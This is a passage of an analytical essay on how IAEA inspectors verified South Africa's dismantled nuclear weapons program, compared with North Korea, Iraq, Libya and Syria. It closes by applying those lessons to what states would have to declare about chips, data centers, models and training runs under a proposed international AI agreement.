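By then the government was under pressure. In late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that expected to win the coming elections, began to charge that the government might be hiding weapon-grade uranium from the IAEA. Newspapers had reported the size of the stock and described old weapons buildings at Pelindaba. De Klerk acknowledged in his speech that such charges were "beginning to take on the dimensions of a campaign". Kelley adds that the government saw the end of apartheid coming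 and, before it left office, wanted outside confirmation that the weapons were gone.

On 17 March, de Klerk had ordered officials to destroy the program's documents, and they finished on 23 March, the day before his speech. They had been destroying drawings, photographs and weapon components since 1992, and most of the classified papers were gone by the time of the announcement.

The government had a respectable reason to burn its papers, because bomb designs are dangerous in anyone's hands. The inspectors themselves later recommended destroying what was left. But a government that wanted to hide part of its program would also have burned its papers that week. Because of the timing, the inspectors could never compare the official history with the full archive and had to work from the surviving records.

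### The weapons investigation

After the announcement, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the team and told it to assess the former weapons program as well as the uranium, according to von Baeckmann and colleagues. The team had to check that all the nuclear material had returned to peaceful use, that South Africa had destroyed the weapon parts and specialized equipment, and that nobody was still using the buildings for weapons work. It also had to judge whether South Africa's account of the program was correct and complete.

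No agreement required South Africa to allow the visits. Kelley describes the three main ones, in April–May, June and August 1993, as voluntary "transparency visits" rather than inspections in the legal sense. Teams of about 12 people could look around, ask questions and report what they found, but they could not order corrections. Many team members had worked in Iraq, where they had become used to lies and obstruction, and the first meetings were tense. Kelley says the tension passed within a day or two.

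By September 1993 the IAEA had sent 22 missions to South Africa, roughly one a month since November 1991, and carried out more than 150 inspections at individual sites. Nearly all of this work concerned uranium. Kelley estimates that investigating the weapons themselves took about 30 person-days in the field. The three main visits lasted 27 days in total by the IAEA's dates, so his estimate is equivalent to little more than one person working throughout those visits.

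Kelley, a former American weapons engineer, did most of the review of the weapon designs. The IAEA must not spread knowledge of bomb design, so only someone who already had clearance from a nuclear-armed state could study the designs, and he was the agency's only such employee. A Russian contractor helped in June. Kelley was also bound not to pass American weapon design information to the agency, so he gave Hans Blix a written statement of his findings without the details. His colleagues could check the uranium figures and the part numbers, but they had to take his word on whether the designs made sense.

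#### Interviews

The team pieced together the program's history from official documents, program records and interviews with the main people involved at each site. South Africa gave it wide access to staff, and Kelley credits this with much of the success. Interviews could also reveal things the government did not know. At Somchem, an ammunition plant near Cape Town, staff explained that they had been studying depleted uranium for armor-piercing weapons. The Armscor guide and the officials from the Department of Foreign Affairs had never heard of this work and were badly embarrassed. The AEC had been casting and machining the metal for the project without telling its superiors and without safeguards.

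The IAEA found no link between the nuclear program and the tests of these weapons at a firing range called Alkantpan. The episode still matters for judging whether a declaration is complete, because the officials who sign it can be honest and still omit something that a workshop under them never told them about.

In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion, and many people suspected South Africa. When inspectors asked about it, as they did several times, senior officials replied in almost the same words each time that South Africa had never used information from any nuclear test in its weapons program. This did not directly deny that South Africa had carried out a test or helped another country with one, though officials did say in private that South Africa had not tested. The production records were better evidence.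 The Y-Plant had broken down in August 1979, and Kelley says the team's analysis supported the claim that South Africa probably did not yet have enough HEU for a test.

#### Build logs and dismantling lists

South Africa had dismantled its weapons before the inspectors arrived, in what the Arms Control Association's *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* calls "do-it-yourself" denuclearization. The inspectors had only the remaining records and components to examine. Armscor had kept log books that recorded how it had built each weapon, part by part, with identification numbers. It had also kept short handwritten lists of the component systems it had removed from the deliverable weapons, and some damaged or partly destroyed components.

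The team compared the log books, the dismantling list and the remaining parts. If a log book gave the number of a component used in a particular weapon, the inspectors could look for it in the dismantling list and, in some cases, find the part itself. Perricos told PNNL that he spent about four days doing this in a vault, surrounded by papers. The papers were in Afrikaans, which he could not read, so he brought in a Norwegian colleague who had lived in a Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The IAEA reported that the numbers on the remaining parts agreed with the records.

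This was good evidence that Armscor had taken apart the weapons it said it had built, because faking it would have meant inventing years of workshop records and matching them to real scrap. But the evidence was incomplete. Officials said they had kept no dismantling records for the first device, which was used only for demonstration, or for the experimental models that preceded the production weapons. If Armscor had built an eighth weapon and withheld its log book, everything the team saw would still have matched. The only real protection against that was accounting for the uranium, since another weapon would have needed about 55 more kilograms of HEU.

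After the comparison, the team advised South Africa to destroy the remaining sensitive parts, drawings and photographs. The parts had to be destroyed so thoroughly that nobody could measure their critical dimensions or recognize their function, and that rebuilding them would be no faster or cheaper than starting again. South Africa was to keep the archive for three more months in case questions came up, then destroy that too. Perricos remembered filling big trucks with the records and burning them in the desert. The destruction made the weapons harder to rebuild, but it also prevented anyone from repeating the check.

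#### Following the HEU

The AEC and Armscor had both kept records of the HEU they transferred to each other. The team audited these transfers and concluded that all the HEU supplied to Armscor had returned to the AEC and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect in September 1991. It reached the same conclusion about the HEU that workers at the Circle had made into alloy for SAFARI fuel.

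Armscor had melted the weapon cores into ingots, so inspectors could no longer count the cores and had to rely on Armscor's records. These were probably better than the AEC's records of its tails, because HEU was the most valuable material in the building and Armscor guarded it closely. According to ISIS, staff weighed the HEU to the nearest tenth of a gram before it left the vault each morning and again before it went back at night. The dismantling records were detailed enough for the team to match Armscor's figures to the AEC's.

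An audit like this can show that Armscor kept back none of the HEU the AEC gave it, but it can't detect HEU that the AEC made and never recorded. To check for that, the inspectors still depended on their much less precise estimate of the Y-Plant's capacity.

#### Choosing the sites

South Africa gave the team a provisional list of places connected with the program, and the team added others. Before the visits, an American expert had briefed the team on facilities and activities the United States knew about. The inspectors went to the Circle and to the newer laboratories next to it, which Armscor was just finishing when the program ended. They saw an abandoned coal mine at Witbank that had held the first device for a time, and a vault built for nuclear weapons in an army ammunition depot at Roedtan. This time they also went to Gouriqua.

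Some leads came to nothing. Someone told the IAEA they had noticed the same oddly shaped white truck at Vastrap, at Pelindaba and at the headquarters of Kentron, the Armscor contractor that managed the Circle. Inspectors found the truck at the Kentron site, looked inside and discovered that it was a mobile darkroom.

The IAEA did not publish which sites South Africa had volunteered and which the team had found itself. The distinction matters for judging completeness, because visits to places on the state's own list mainly test whether the state described them correctly. If the team also chose a dozen places of its own and found nothing new at any of them, that would be much better evidence that the list was complete. The agency said only that it had no information suggesting an undeclared facility, and that South Africa had arranged access to every facility the team asked for.

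#### Filling the shafts

Closing the Vastrap shafts was the most visible part of the work. The two sides agreed to count a shaft as useless once reopening it would be harder or more expensive than drilling a new one. Armscor drew up the plan with suggestions from the IAEA and began the work in June 1993. After some practical difficulties, workers filled the shafts with sand and cast reinforced concrete plugs at several depths between 26 and 30 July, while IAEA inspectors watched.

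The range was in a nature reserve, so the crew had to truck in sand from Upington even though there was sand all around them. Kelley also describes a concrete cap over one shaft. Rodents and birds had run across the wet concrete, and photographs recorded their tracks. Anyone who secretly removed and replaced the cap would have had to reproduce the tracks, so they worked much like the seals that the IAEA puts on containers of nuclear material.

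### What stayed out of reach

The largest gap in the records concerned natural and depleted uranium. Engineers had used both in experimental devices, for instance as a stand-in for the HEU projectile. Neither the AEC nor Armscor had recorded how much went into the program. They told the inspectors they had regarded the uranium as ordinary metal with little nuclear significance or financial value. The inspectors measured what had come back to the AEC and found that it agreed with the summary records. They reported no sign that "substantial amounts" were missing, but they could not calculate a shortfall without knowing how much had gone in.

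This hardly matters for the weapons question, because neither kind of uranium can fuel a bomb of the South African type. It matters more for understanding declarations. The AEC had neglected its tails for the same reason, and in both cases the inspectors had trouble with material that its owners had thought not valuable enough to measure.

South Africa had also set two limits in advance. Inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers of materials, equipment, computer programs or expertise, because the suppliers had broken international sanctions and people still in South Africa might face prosecution. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the weapons. South Africa had only recently stopped fighting in Angola and did not want to reveal its conventional forces. But it opened its missile program to the United States under a separate arrangement,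 and American teams destroyed much of it.

Kelley thought the limits reasonable and says that they "did not impede resolution". He is probably right about the question he had been sent to answer, which was whether South Africa had dismantled the weapons it described. Inspectors could trace the HEU from a bomb without knowing how the bomb was mounted on an aircraft. The ban on asking about suppliers is harder to dismiss. HEU bought abroad would not appear in the Y-Plant's records, and foreign sales records are one of the few ways to learn of equipment for a second, hidden plant. Nothing suggests that South Africa had foreign HEU or a second plant, but the inspectors had agreed not to ask about the purchases that could have revealed them.

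Kelley's own earlier account, from 2020, shows that the restrictions could keep inspectors from seeing relevant work. While the inspectors waited at Somchem, their hosts showed them a publicity film that included workers winding fiber into tubes for missile bodies. The same technique is used to make rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines in most modern enrichment plants. The team asked to see the workshop. The managers left the room, came back with an official from the Department of Foreign Affairs and refused, and the team accepted that centrifuges were outside the scope of its visit. Kelley describes this as one of the few refusals and faults the IAEA for not pressing harder, but in 2023 he wrote that South Africa had granted all requests.

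The agency knew about the centrifuge work. Its 1992 team had seen test stands and rotors at Pelindaba, including some carbon-fiber rotors, and the AEC had said that it abandoned the project in 1991. But Kelley learned years later that Somchem had made carbon-fiber rotor tubes for a promising centrifuge program. He says that the program's hardware and documents disappeared, and that many South Africans later worked for the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to Libya and Iran. So the inspectors could establish what had happened to the six weapons and still leave an important question about enrichment unanswered.

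Pabian's history of the Vastrap shed gives a different reason for caution. Armscor chose a structure with an innocent use, conventional weapons testing, and put it where it would not look strange. In 1992 the disguise also deceived inspectors standing inside the shed. With an agreed limit, inspectors at least know what they don't know, but at Vastrap they got a plausible false answer from a state that had already joined the NPT and was giving them everything else they asked for. South Africa kept up its cover stories for 20 months after accession, until de Klerk ended them with the 1993 disclosure. Pabian accordingly treats that disclosure as a better basis for confidence than accession.

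South Africa also gave the IAEA a standing invitation. Perricos remembered a letter promising access "anytime, anyplace". The version that the IAEA published is narrower, offering full access to any place connected with the former weapons program and case-by-case access elsewhere. It still let inspectors return if a former employee talked or a document surfaced. That was a real possibility, because the ANC was likely to take over the government within a year or so and had already accused its predecessors of hiding uranium. It would soon have had access to anything that de Klerk's officials had kept back, and strong reason to expose it.

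## How firm the finding became, and how other states compare

The ANC won the election of April 1994 and took over the ministries and laboratories of the government it had accused of hiding uranium. No hidden stock has been found in the three decades since. New governments in Libya and Syria did find weapons that their predecessors had not declared, so the lack of a similar find in South Africa is some evidence that its declaration was complete. That evidence would be stronger if de Klerk's officials had not burned most of the weapons program's papers in 1993.

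### The work that remained

By September 1993 the IAEA had reached a conclusion about South Africa's highly enriched uranium, but the Belfer Center chapter notes that inspectors were still checking how much low-enriched uranium the country had produced. A state can't make a bomb from low-enriched uranium, but having it gives the state a head start, because enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes more than half the work of enriching it to weapon grade.

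Inspectors settled most of this by correcting the Z-Plant's accounts, and by 1995, according to Kelley, the IAEA had officially finished verifying that the initial report was correct. But until 2012 inspectors were still working out the contents of some of the HEU waste, including mixed drums and contaminated filters. Kelley calls this an accounting problem and says nobody feared that the weapons program would re-emerge.

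The IAEA also monitored the program's machine tools, presses and other equipment that had civilian uses. Other industries gradually took these over, and in 2004 the agency ended its special oversight of the old weapons sites and equipment. The safeguards agreement had never required that oversight. Ordinary inspections of nuclear material continued.

By then inspectors had stronger legal rights. In September 2002 South Africa adopted an Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement that the IAEA had designed in 1997, largely in response to Iraq. Under the protocol, a state must describe every building on a nuclear site, list its uranium mines and ore plants, and report work such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, even where no uranium is present. Inspectors can visit any part of a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. Their rights are narrower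 elsewhere. They can ask to take environmental samples at a location they name, but if the state can't let them in, it may offer another way to settle the question.

If these rules had applied in 1991, South Africa would have had to list the ore plants it left out and any workshop that was making rotor tubes at the time. The Circle would still have been hard to find, because it was outside the declared sites and the IAEA would have needed a reason to ask about it. The protocol's main effect was to oblige South Africa to give the IAEA access. Until 2002, the agency had relied partly on the standing invitation from de Klerk's government, which any later government could have withdrawn.

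### What the broader conclusion asserts

In 2010 the IAEA drew its "broader conclusion" for South Africa for the first time, concluding that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency draws this conclusion only for states with both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and only if it has found no sign that the state diverted declared material from peaceful use and no sign of undeclared material or activities. For a state without the protocol, its conclusion covers only the declared material. The IAEA makes a new judgment every year.

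The evidence is still that inspectors have found no signs of anything undeclared, as in 1992. Finding none means more when inspectors can look in more places, and their wider access was the main difference between the two dates.

The IAEA's rules explain much of the delay. South Africa could not qualify before 2002, and for the first six years there was no model protocol to sign. The eight years after that are harder to explain. Kelley points to the difficulty of measuring a decades-old program from handwritten logs when other documents are missing, and he expects countries with larger nuclear industries to take decades too. The waste drums can't have been the obstacle, because the IAEA reached its conclusion two years before it finished with them, evidently judging that they contained too little uranium to matter.

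Inspectors can reach a favorable finding and still miss something. In 2014 Iraq reported some kilograms of uranium compounds in Mosul, far too little for a weapon. The IAEA's safeguards department had apparently not known about them. Kelley writes in one passage that Iraq had received the broader conclusion in 2012, but in another that as of 2018 it had only the narrower finding about declared material. Either way, inspectors had worked in Iraq for years with far greater powers than they ever had in South Africa, and they still missed the material.

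South Africa kept its HEU, including hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable metal, and has used it to make medical isotopes under inspection. Libya had to give up even a single cylinder of uranium gas. IAEA rules let any state in good standing hold such material, so Kelley attributes the difference to how far other governments trusted the two countries. Forden (2022), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that irreversible disarmament requires both verification and something that stops the country from rearming. A lack of HEU would not stop South Africa, so the second condition depends on continued inspection and the country's politics. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* describes the remaining nuclear capabilities as a target for outsiders seeking material.

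Nobody can now repeat the investigation behind the finding. The IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa sometime in the late 1990s. Some of them turned up in 2008, and the agency shredded them. No copies existed elsewhere, because the IAEA had circulated the inspection reports and photographs only to a small group in Vienna. The inspectors have all retired, and many have died.

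This is a serious loss. According to VERTIC (2021), a London research group on verification, South Africa is the only case in which anyone has tried to verify how much bomb material an enrichment program had made outside international safeguards. The group held a workshop on whether the result amounted to "sufficient assurance", a term that no treaty defines. Governments were willing to accept South Africa's declaration despite some remaining uncertainty, but they might not have done the same for a less trusted country.

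### Four declarations that fell short

#### North Korea

In its initial report to the IAEA in May 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel just once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples to check this.

Fresh plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so a laboratory can date the separation by measuring the americium in a sample. The North Korean samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that had supposedly come from the same operation. North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it declared, but the samples could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

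To check North Korea's 1992 declaration, the IAEA wanted to examine two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. It asked for a "special inspection", which safeguards agreements allow at undeclared places. North Korea refused in 1993 and announced that it would leave the NPT. Kelley counts only one other special inspection in about 50 years, in Romania in 1992, which the Romanian government had invited. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a history of four IAEA cases, explains that a refusal could work because governments were reluctant to abandon an effort that might still succeed, so they had an incentive to negotiate with a state that kept inspectors out. Inspectors never established that North Korea's declaration was correct and complete.

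#### Iraq

Iraq's first declaration after the 1991 war was a few paragraphs long and covered only what the IAEA already knew. An inspector in the PNNL interviews described it as "not the most reliable". Within weeks, inspection teams had found undeclared plants and tons of undeclared material.

Inspectors found Iraq's undeclared nuclear work through intelligence, seized documents and a defection rather than by auditing Iraq's accounts. Satellite images and American specialists led them to the uranium enrichment program. Western intelligence services had followed the centrifuge purchases for years, so inspectors could look for machine tools by serial number. In September 1991, teams raided two office buildings before dawn and found progress reports on the bomb program. Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a parking lot for several days before letting them leave with the papers. After Hussein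 Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons program, defected to Jordan in 1995, Iraqi officials handed over many documents they had been withholding.

Iraq meanwhile issued several versions of what it called its full, final and complete declaration. These grew to hundreds of pages, and inspectors eventually judged the nuclear account largely complete. Kelley estimates that the nuclear teams spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. The weapons investigation in South Africa took about 30 person-days. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since inspectors in South Africa also spent hundreds of person-days on uranium, but the effort in Iraq was still much larger.

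Even an accurate declaration can fail if the governments reading it have no reason to accept it. In December 2002 Iraq submitted another declaration, 11,807 pages long according to the Arms Control Association, covering all its weapons programs and related civilian plants. Its central nuclear claim, that the program was over, was true. Inspectors searched Iraqi trading companies and established that the aluminum tubes the United States had called centrifuge parts were for rockets. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003, and its own survey team later confirmed that Iraq had no nuclear program. Kelley complains that some governments had kept minor questions open because nobody was likely to resolve them.

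#### Libya

The IAEA's accounting did not expose Libya's centrifuge program either. In October 2003 Britain and others intercepted centrifuge parts bound for Libya. A company in Malaysia had made many of them, but it handled no uranium, so the agency had no reason to inspect it.

Libya then opened the program to inspection and volunteered a set of bomb drawings from Pakistan that Western intelligence had not known about. Two weapons specialists spent about 30 person-days in the field and saw around 20 sites. Libya's short written account of its weapons work said that it had not begun to build a weapon. Kelley, one of the two specialists, judged this largely true. He also noticed that every declared site was within about 100 kilometers of Tripoli, in a country that stretches far into the Sahara, but he had no outside information on where else to look. Officials refused to release financial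 records, apparently to hide corruption.

Libya quickly stopped cooperating once it had what it wanted, an end to sanctions. Its separate 2004 chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities found and declared munitions filled with mustard agent that his government had left out.

#### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. According to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks* (2025), Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, oversaw the removal of all the declared chemicals in 2014 and verified the destruction of the declared production plants. These checks covered only what Syria had declared, though some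 people took them to mean that it had no chemical weapons left. Bashar al-Assad's government later admitted that the declaration was incomplete and repeatedly amended it.

Inspectors knew for more than a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014 on they raised 26 issues with it, some involving large quantities of chemical agents, and by May 2026 they had closed seven. While Assad remained in power, they could show that his account was inconsistent but could not find what he had hidden.

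Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved in the program. By May 2026, teams had visited over 20 places, interviewed former weapons scientists and found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels. That month they discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). The OPCW's director-general said the find confirmed its view that the old government had "withheld information", according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

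Syria added 42 aerial bombs to its declaration and destroyed them in August. The bombs were unfilled, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026), which also lists a newly found production plant and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The August destruction was the first of any chemical weapons in Syria that the OPCW had verified since 2014. In early November, inspectors identified more suspected equipment, according to Ibrahim's report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

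Syria's new government has strong reasons to expose Assad's omissions and has handed over more than 60,000 pages, but its ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe Syria would ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration". Israeli air strikes hit known weapons sites after Assad fell. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation.

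### The programs nobody inspected

South Africa also had secret chemical and biological weapons programs in the 1980s, and no international body verified that it had ended them. The government closed the chemical program before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995. The biological work broke a treaty that South Africa had ratified in 1975, but that treaty has no body to carry out inspections. Much of what the public knows about these programs came out in 1998 at hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes.

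South Africa had broken no agreement by building nuclear weapons, so its government risked much less by admitting to them than by admitting to germ weapons. An international agency was also ready to certify that the nuclear program was over. The government's openness about nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence of how it would have behaved if it had broken an agreement.

### Model or exception

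Stumpf presents South Africa as a model of transparency because it gave inspectors records and access that the law did not require. Kelley, whose own work depended on this cooperation, also praises it, but he warns against assuming that an agency that succeeded in South Africa could do the same elsewhere. Unlike a government that gives way under threat or still hopes to keep something, South Africa had dismantled its weapons before anyone asked and wanted outsiders to confirm it.

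Both readings fit the record. Other states could copy what South Africa did, but inspectors can't assume they will want to. So Kelley draws his six lessons from how inspections were carried out in all three countries where he worked, with an occasional example from elsewhere.

| Kelley's lesson | One of the cases behind it |
|---|---|
| Do not destroy evidence before analyzing it thoroughly | Inspectors in Iraq destroyed centrifuge rotors and lost the chance to learn how the designs had developed |
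| Do not give away rights, because they are hard to recover | The IAEA stopped visiting Libyan missile factories that had furnaces suitable for melting uranium, because they handled no nuclear material |
| Send inspectors with broad industrial experience | American nuclear specialists could tell that a North Korean tunnel complex was not a reactor, but not what it was |
| Protect sensitive information | Inspectors showed Iraqi officials maps based on secret satellite images, and the Iraqis used the American building numbers to confuse them |
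| Expect objections even to successful disarmament | France and Russia were reluctant to take back HEU they had supplied to Iraq |
| Protect the inspectors' integrity | The UN commission in Iraq let some inspectors plant sensors unrelated to their mandate, which ruined its reputation |

The lesson about preserving evidence is the hardest to follow, because there are often good reasons to destroy it. Inspectors in Iraq at first expected to have as little as 90 days and wanted the equipment gone before they had to leave. In 1992 they blew up major buildings without first learning what the Iraqis had achieved inside. When the inspectors later asked about one of these buildings, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known about it, since they had blown it up.

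Dangerous records can be kept safely instead of destroyed, as Libya's bomb drawings were. The head of the IAEA first wanted to destroy them on the spot, then agreed to send them to secure stores in the United States and Britain, where they remained the agency's property. Inspectors could thus keep the evidence without leaving it in Libya or in the IAEA's poorly protected offices. The papers from Iraq were also better preserved than those from South Africa. The last head of the nuclear team in Iraq had many of them scanned, and the files survive.

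#### Cooperation and method

The uranium accounting was still necessary despite South Africa's cooperation. The capacity study gave outsiders a reason to believe the declared HEU figure without relying only on the government's good faith. But inspectors depended on the government's disclosure for the history of the weapons, as Vastrap and the Circle had shown.

The other cases suggest that a good method can disprove a declaration without much help from the state, since a single plutonium sample with the wrong date is enough. Confirming a declaration takes far more, because inspectors have to account for everything the state could have made, and usually only the state has the records. North Korea could therefore keep the size of its omission unknown by closing two sites to inspectors. In Iraq, inspectors relied on a military defeat, foreign intelligence and a defector instead of willing cooperation,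 and few agreements could depend on such drastic means.

Syria since 2024 shows that even a willing government can have trouble accounting for a past nuclear program. The government wants the truth known and admits inspectors, but it did not run the program and has had to assemble the history from boxes of paper and former staff. South Africa in 1993, by contrast, had daily logs going back to the 1970s and the people who had operated the Y-Plant.

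## What an AI declaration would have to list

South African officials knew what to list because their safeguards agreement specified the material and facilities to report. No treaty does this for AI, but several groups have drafted agreements or worked out how inspectors could verify one. These proposals give far more detail about chips than about models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. (A GPU is the most common kind of AI chip.) Seven include a register of chip locations, and five include reports on how the chips are used. The comparison covers only hardware, so it has no category for existing models.

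### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI researchers, contains a complete draft treaty and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers describe their numbers as best guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

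The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip. States would have to put every group of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, counted only speed. The later draft also counts memory, to make it harder to spread illegal training across many small groups of chips.

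States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. The ban would start at 10²³ for further training of models that existed when the agreement began. The limit of 16 chips follows from these figures, because 16 H100s running efficiently take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an undeclared group of that size could not easily complete a banned run.

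Each state would have 120 days to find its chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would have to list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the coalition certified their destruction. A similar rule would have helped in South Africa, where much of the accounting trouble came from tails and scrap that the AEC had not thought worth measuring.

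An appendix gives a slower timetable. Authorities would monitor groups of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years to start monitoring groups between 16 and 100. A state could therefore meet the 120-day deadline with a register that everyone expects to be incomplete.

The draft does not require a list of existing models or past training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download the weights of many of these, so the draft limits further training instead of trying to stop people from using them. They also judged that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that more dangerous models would require controls on use as well as training. In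 that case inspectors would need to know which models exist.

One appendix comes closer to a model declaration. It describes how the United States and China could build up to the agreement in stages. In one stage, they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, but not its weights. Scher and colleagues present this as a hypothetical path, not as a recommendation.

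### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework used by the IAEA. Organizations would declare the large groups of chips they own or use, and what they do with them. Inspectors would check whether the chips did the declared work and whether the rules allowed it. To establish that a declaration was complete, they would also have to rule out large undeclared jobs in declared data centers, as well as undeclared data centers and undeclared scattered collections of chips. South Africa presented the same two possibilities, since it could have run the Y-Plant secretly during a supposed stoppage or built a second plant.

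These checks need separate attention because a state that wants to cheat will choose the route inspectors watch least. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check would catch it. Excellent monitoring of declared data centers is therefore little use if a state can easily hide another one. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. This could expose secret work inside a declared data center, but the paper explicitly leaves undeclared chips to other methods.

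A state could also cheat a little in both ways, with each violation too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

They want up to six layers of verification, each able to perform all the checks without the others:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
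- sensors that measure things like power use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Each layer can fail for its own reasons. A state might tamper with the chips, or staff a secret project entirely with people who would never talk. But if there are several layers, the state would have to defeat all of them.

This works only if the layers are independent. In South Africa, a good enough forgery of the AEC's records could have misled inspectors in both the uranium balance and the capacity study. The human layers for AI have a similar weakness, because the interviews and the whistleblower program could both fail if the staff were small and loyal. The technical layers would not depend on loyalty, but Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues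 (2025) similarly judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that inspectors could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Under an agreement signed before that work is done, inspectors would depend heavily on documents and people, as they did in South Africa.

### The entries

A full declaration would cover data centers, chips, models and past training runs. Most of the hardware entries come from existing proposals, and the argument for including most of the others comes from the experience with South Africa's nuclear program.

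| Entry | Basis |
|---|---|
| Data center: location and number of chips | Required in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| Data center: owner | Proposed by Baker and colleagues |
| Data center: power supply and past electricity use | Inferred from South Africa |
| Chips: type, serial number and connections | Required in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| Chips: stored, surplus and broken ones | Required in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
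| Chips: who has held them since purchase | Inferred from South Africa; the draft covers only later transfers |
| Models: training compute | One of the possible rules that Baker and colleagues discuss |
| Models: date, storage locations, copies released or sent abroad | Inferred from South Africa |
| Past training runs: dates, chips used, compute and resulting model | Inferred from South Africa |

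Electricity records belong on the list because they would give inspectors a second check on an operator's logs, as they did at the Y-Plant.

Serial numbers prevent a state from showing inspectors the same chips at two sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count the chips in each data center and then install cameras to confirm they stay there. If the declaration also listed who held each chip previously, inspectors could compare the seller's records with the buyer's, as the IAEA did for HEU that moved between the AEC and Armscor. The state should also declare unused chips in warehouses. The draft appears to cover them, because it groups chips by location whether or not they are connected.

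The model entries are harder to check, because copying a file of weights takes almost no effort and leaves the original in place. But an entry that inspectors can't confirm may still be useful if other evidence could disprove it, as plutonium samples disproved North Korea's declaration. If a state declares that it never sent a model's weights abroad, a single copy found in another country would raise similar doubt about its declaration. The entry should also cover copies saved partway through training, since a late copy may be almost as capable as the finished model.

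A list of past training runs would let inspectors repeat the IAEA's capacity study for data centers. They could calculate how much computing a data center was able to do and subtract everything its owner declared, including running models for customers. The remainder would be the most computing the owner could have used there for hidden training.

The smaller a hidden run is, the more precise the records must be to rule it out. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days. They could complete about 310 runs of that size in a year, so one hidden run would use 0.3 percent of the data center's annual capacity. By comparison, the IAEA had to know the Y-Plant's lifetime output to within about 6 percent to rule out one hidden weapon. Even good records could probably not rule out a run at the draft's legal limit. But a run 100 times larger would occupy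 all 10,000 chips for almost four months, and its absence from the list would be much easier to notice.

### Where to draw the lines

#### Thresholds

Baker and colleagues want to verify the use of thousands of chips over several months, while the MIRI draft starts at 16 chips. The higher threshold would spare universities and small companies and give inspectors far fewer places to visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now but labor-intensive. Small sites are also much harder to find if nobody declares them. But Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. If they do, a threshold of several thousand chips per site would miss a great deal. Baker and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting all the chips an organization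 controls, wherever they are.

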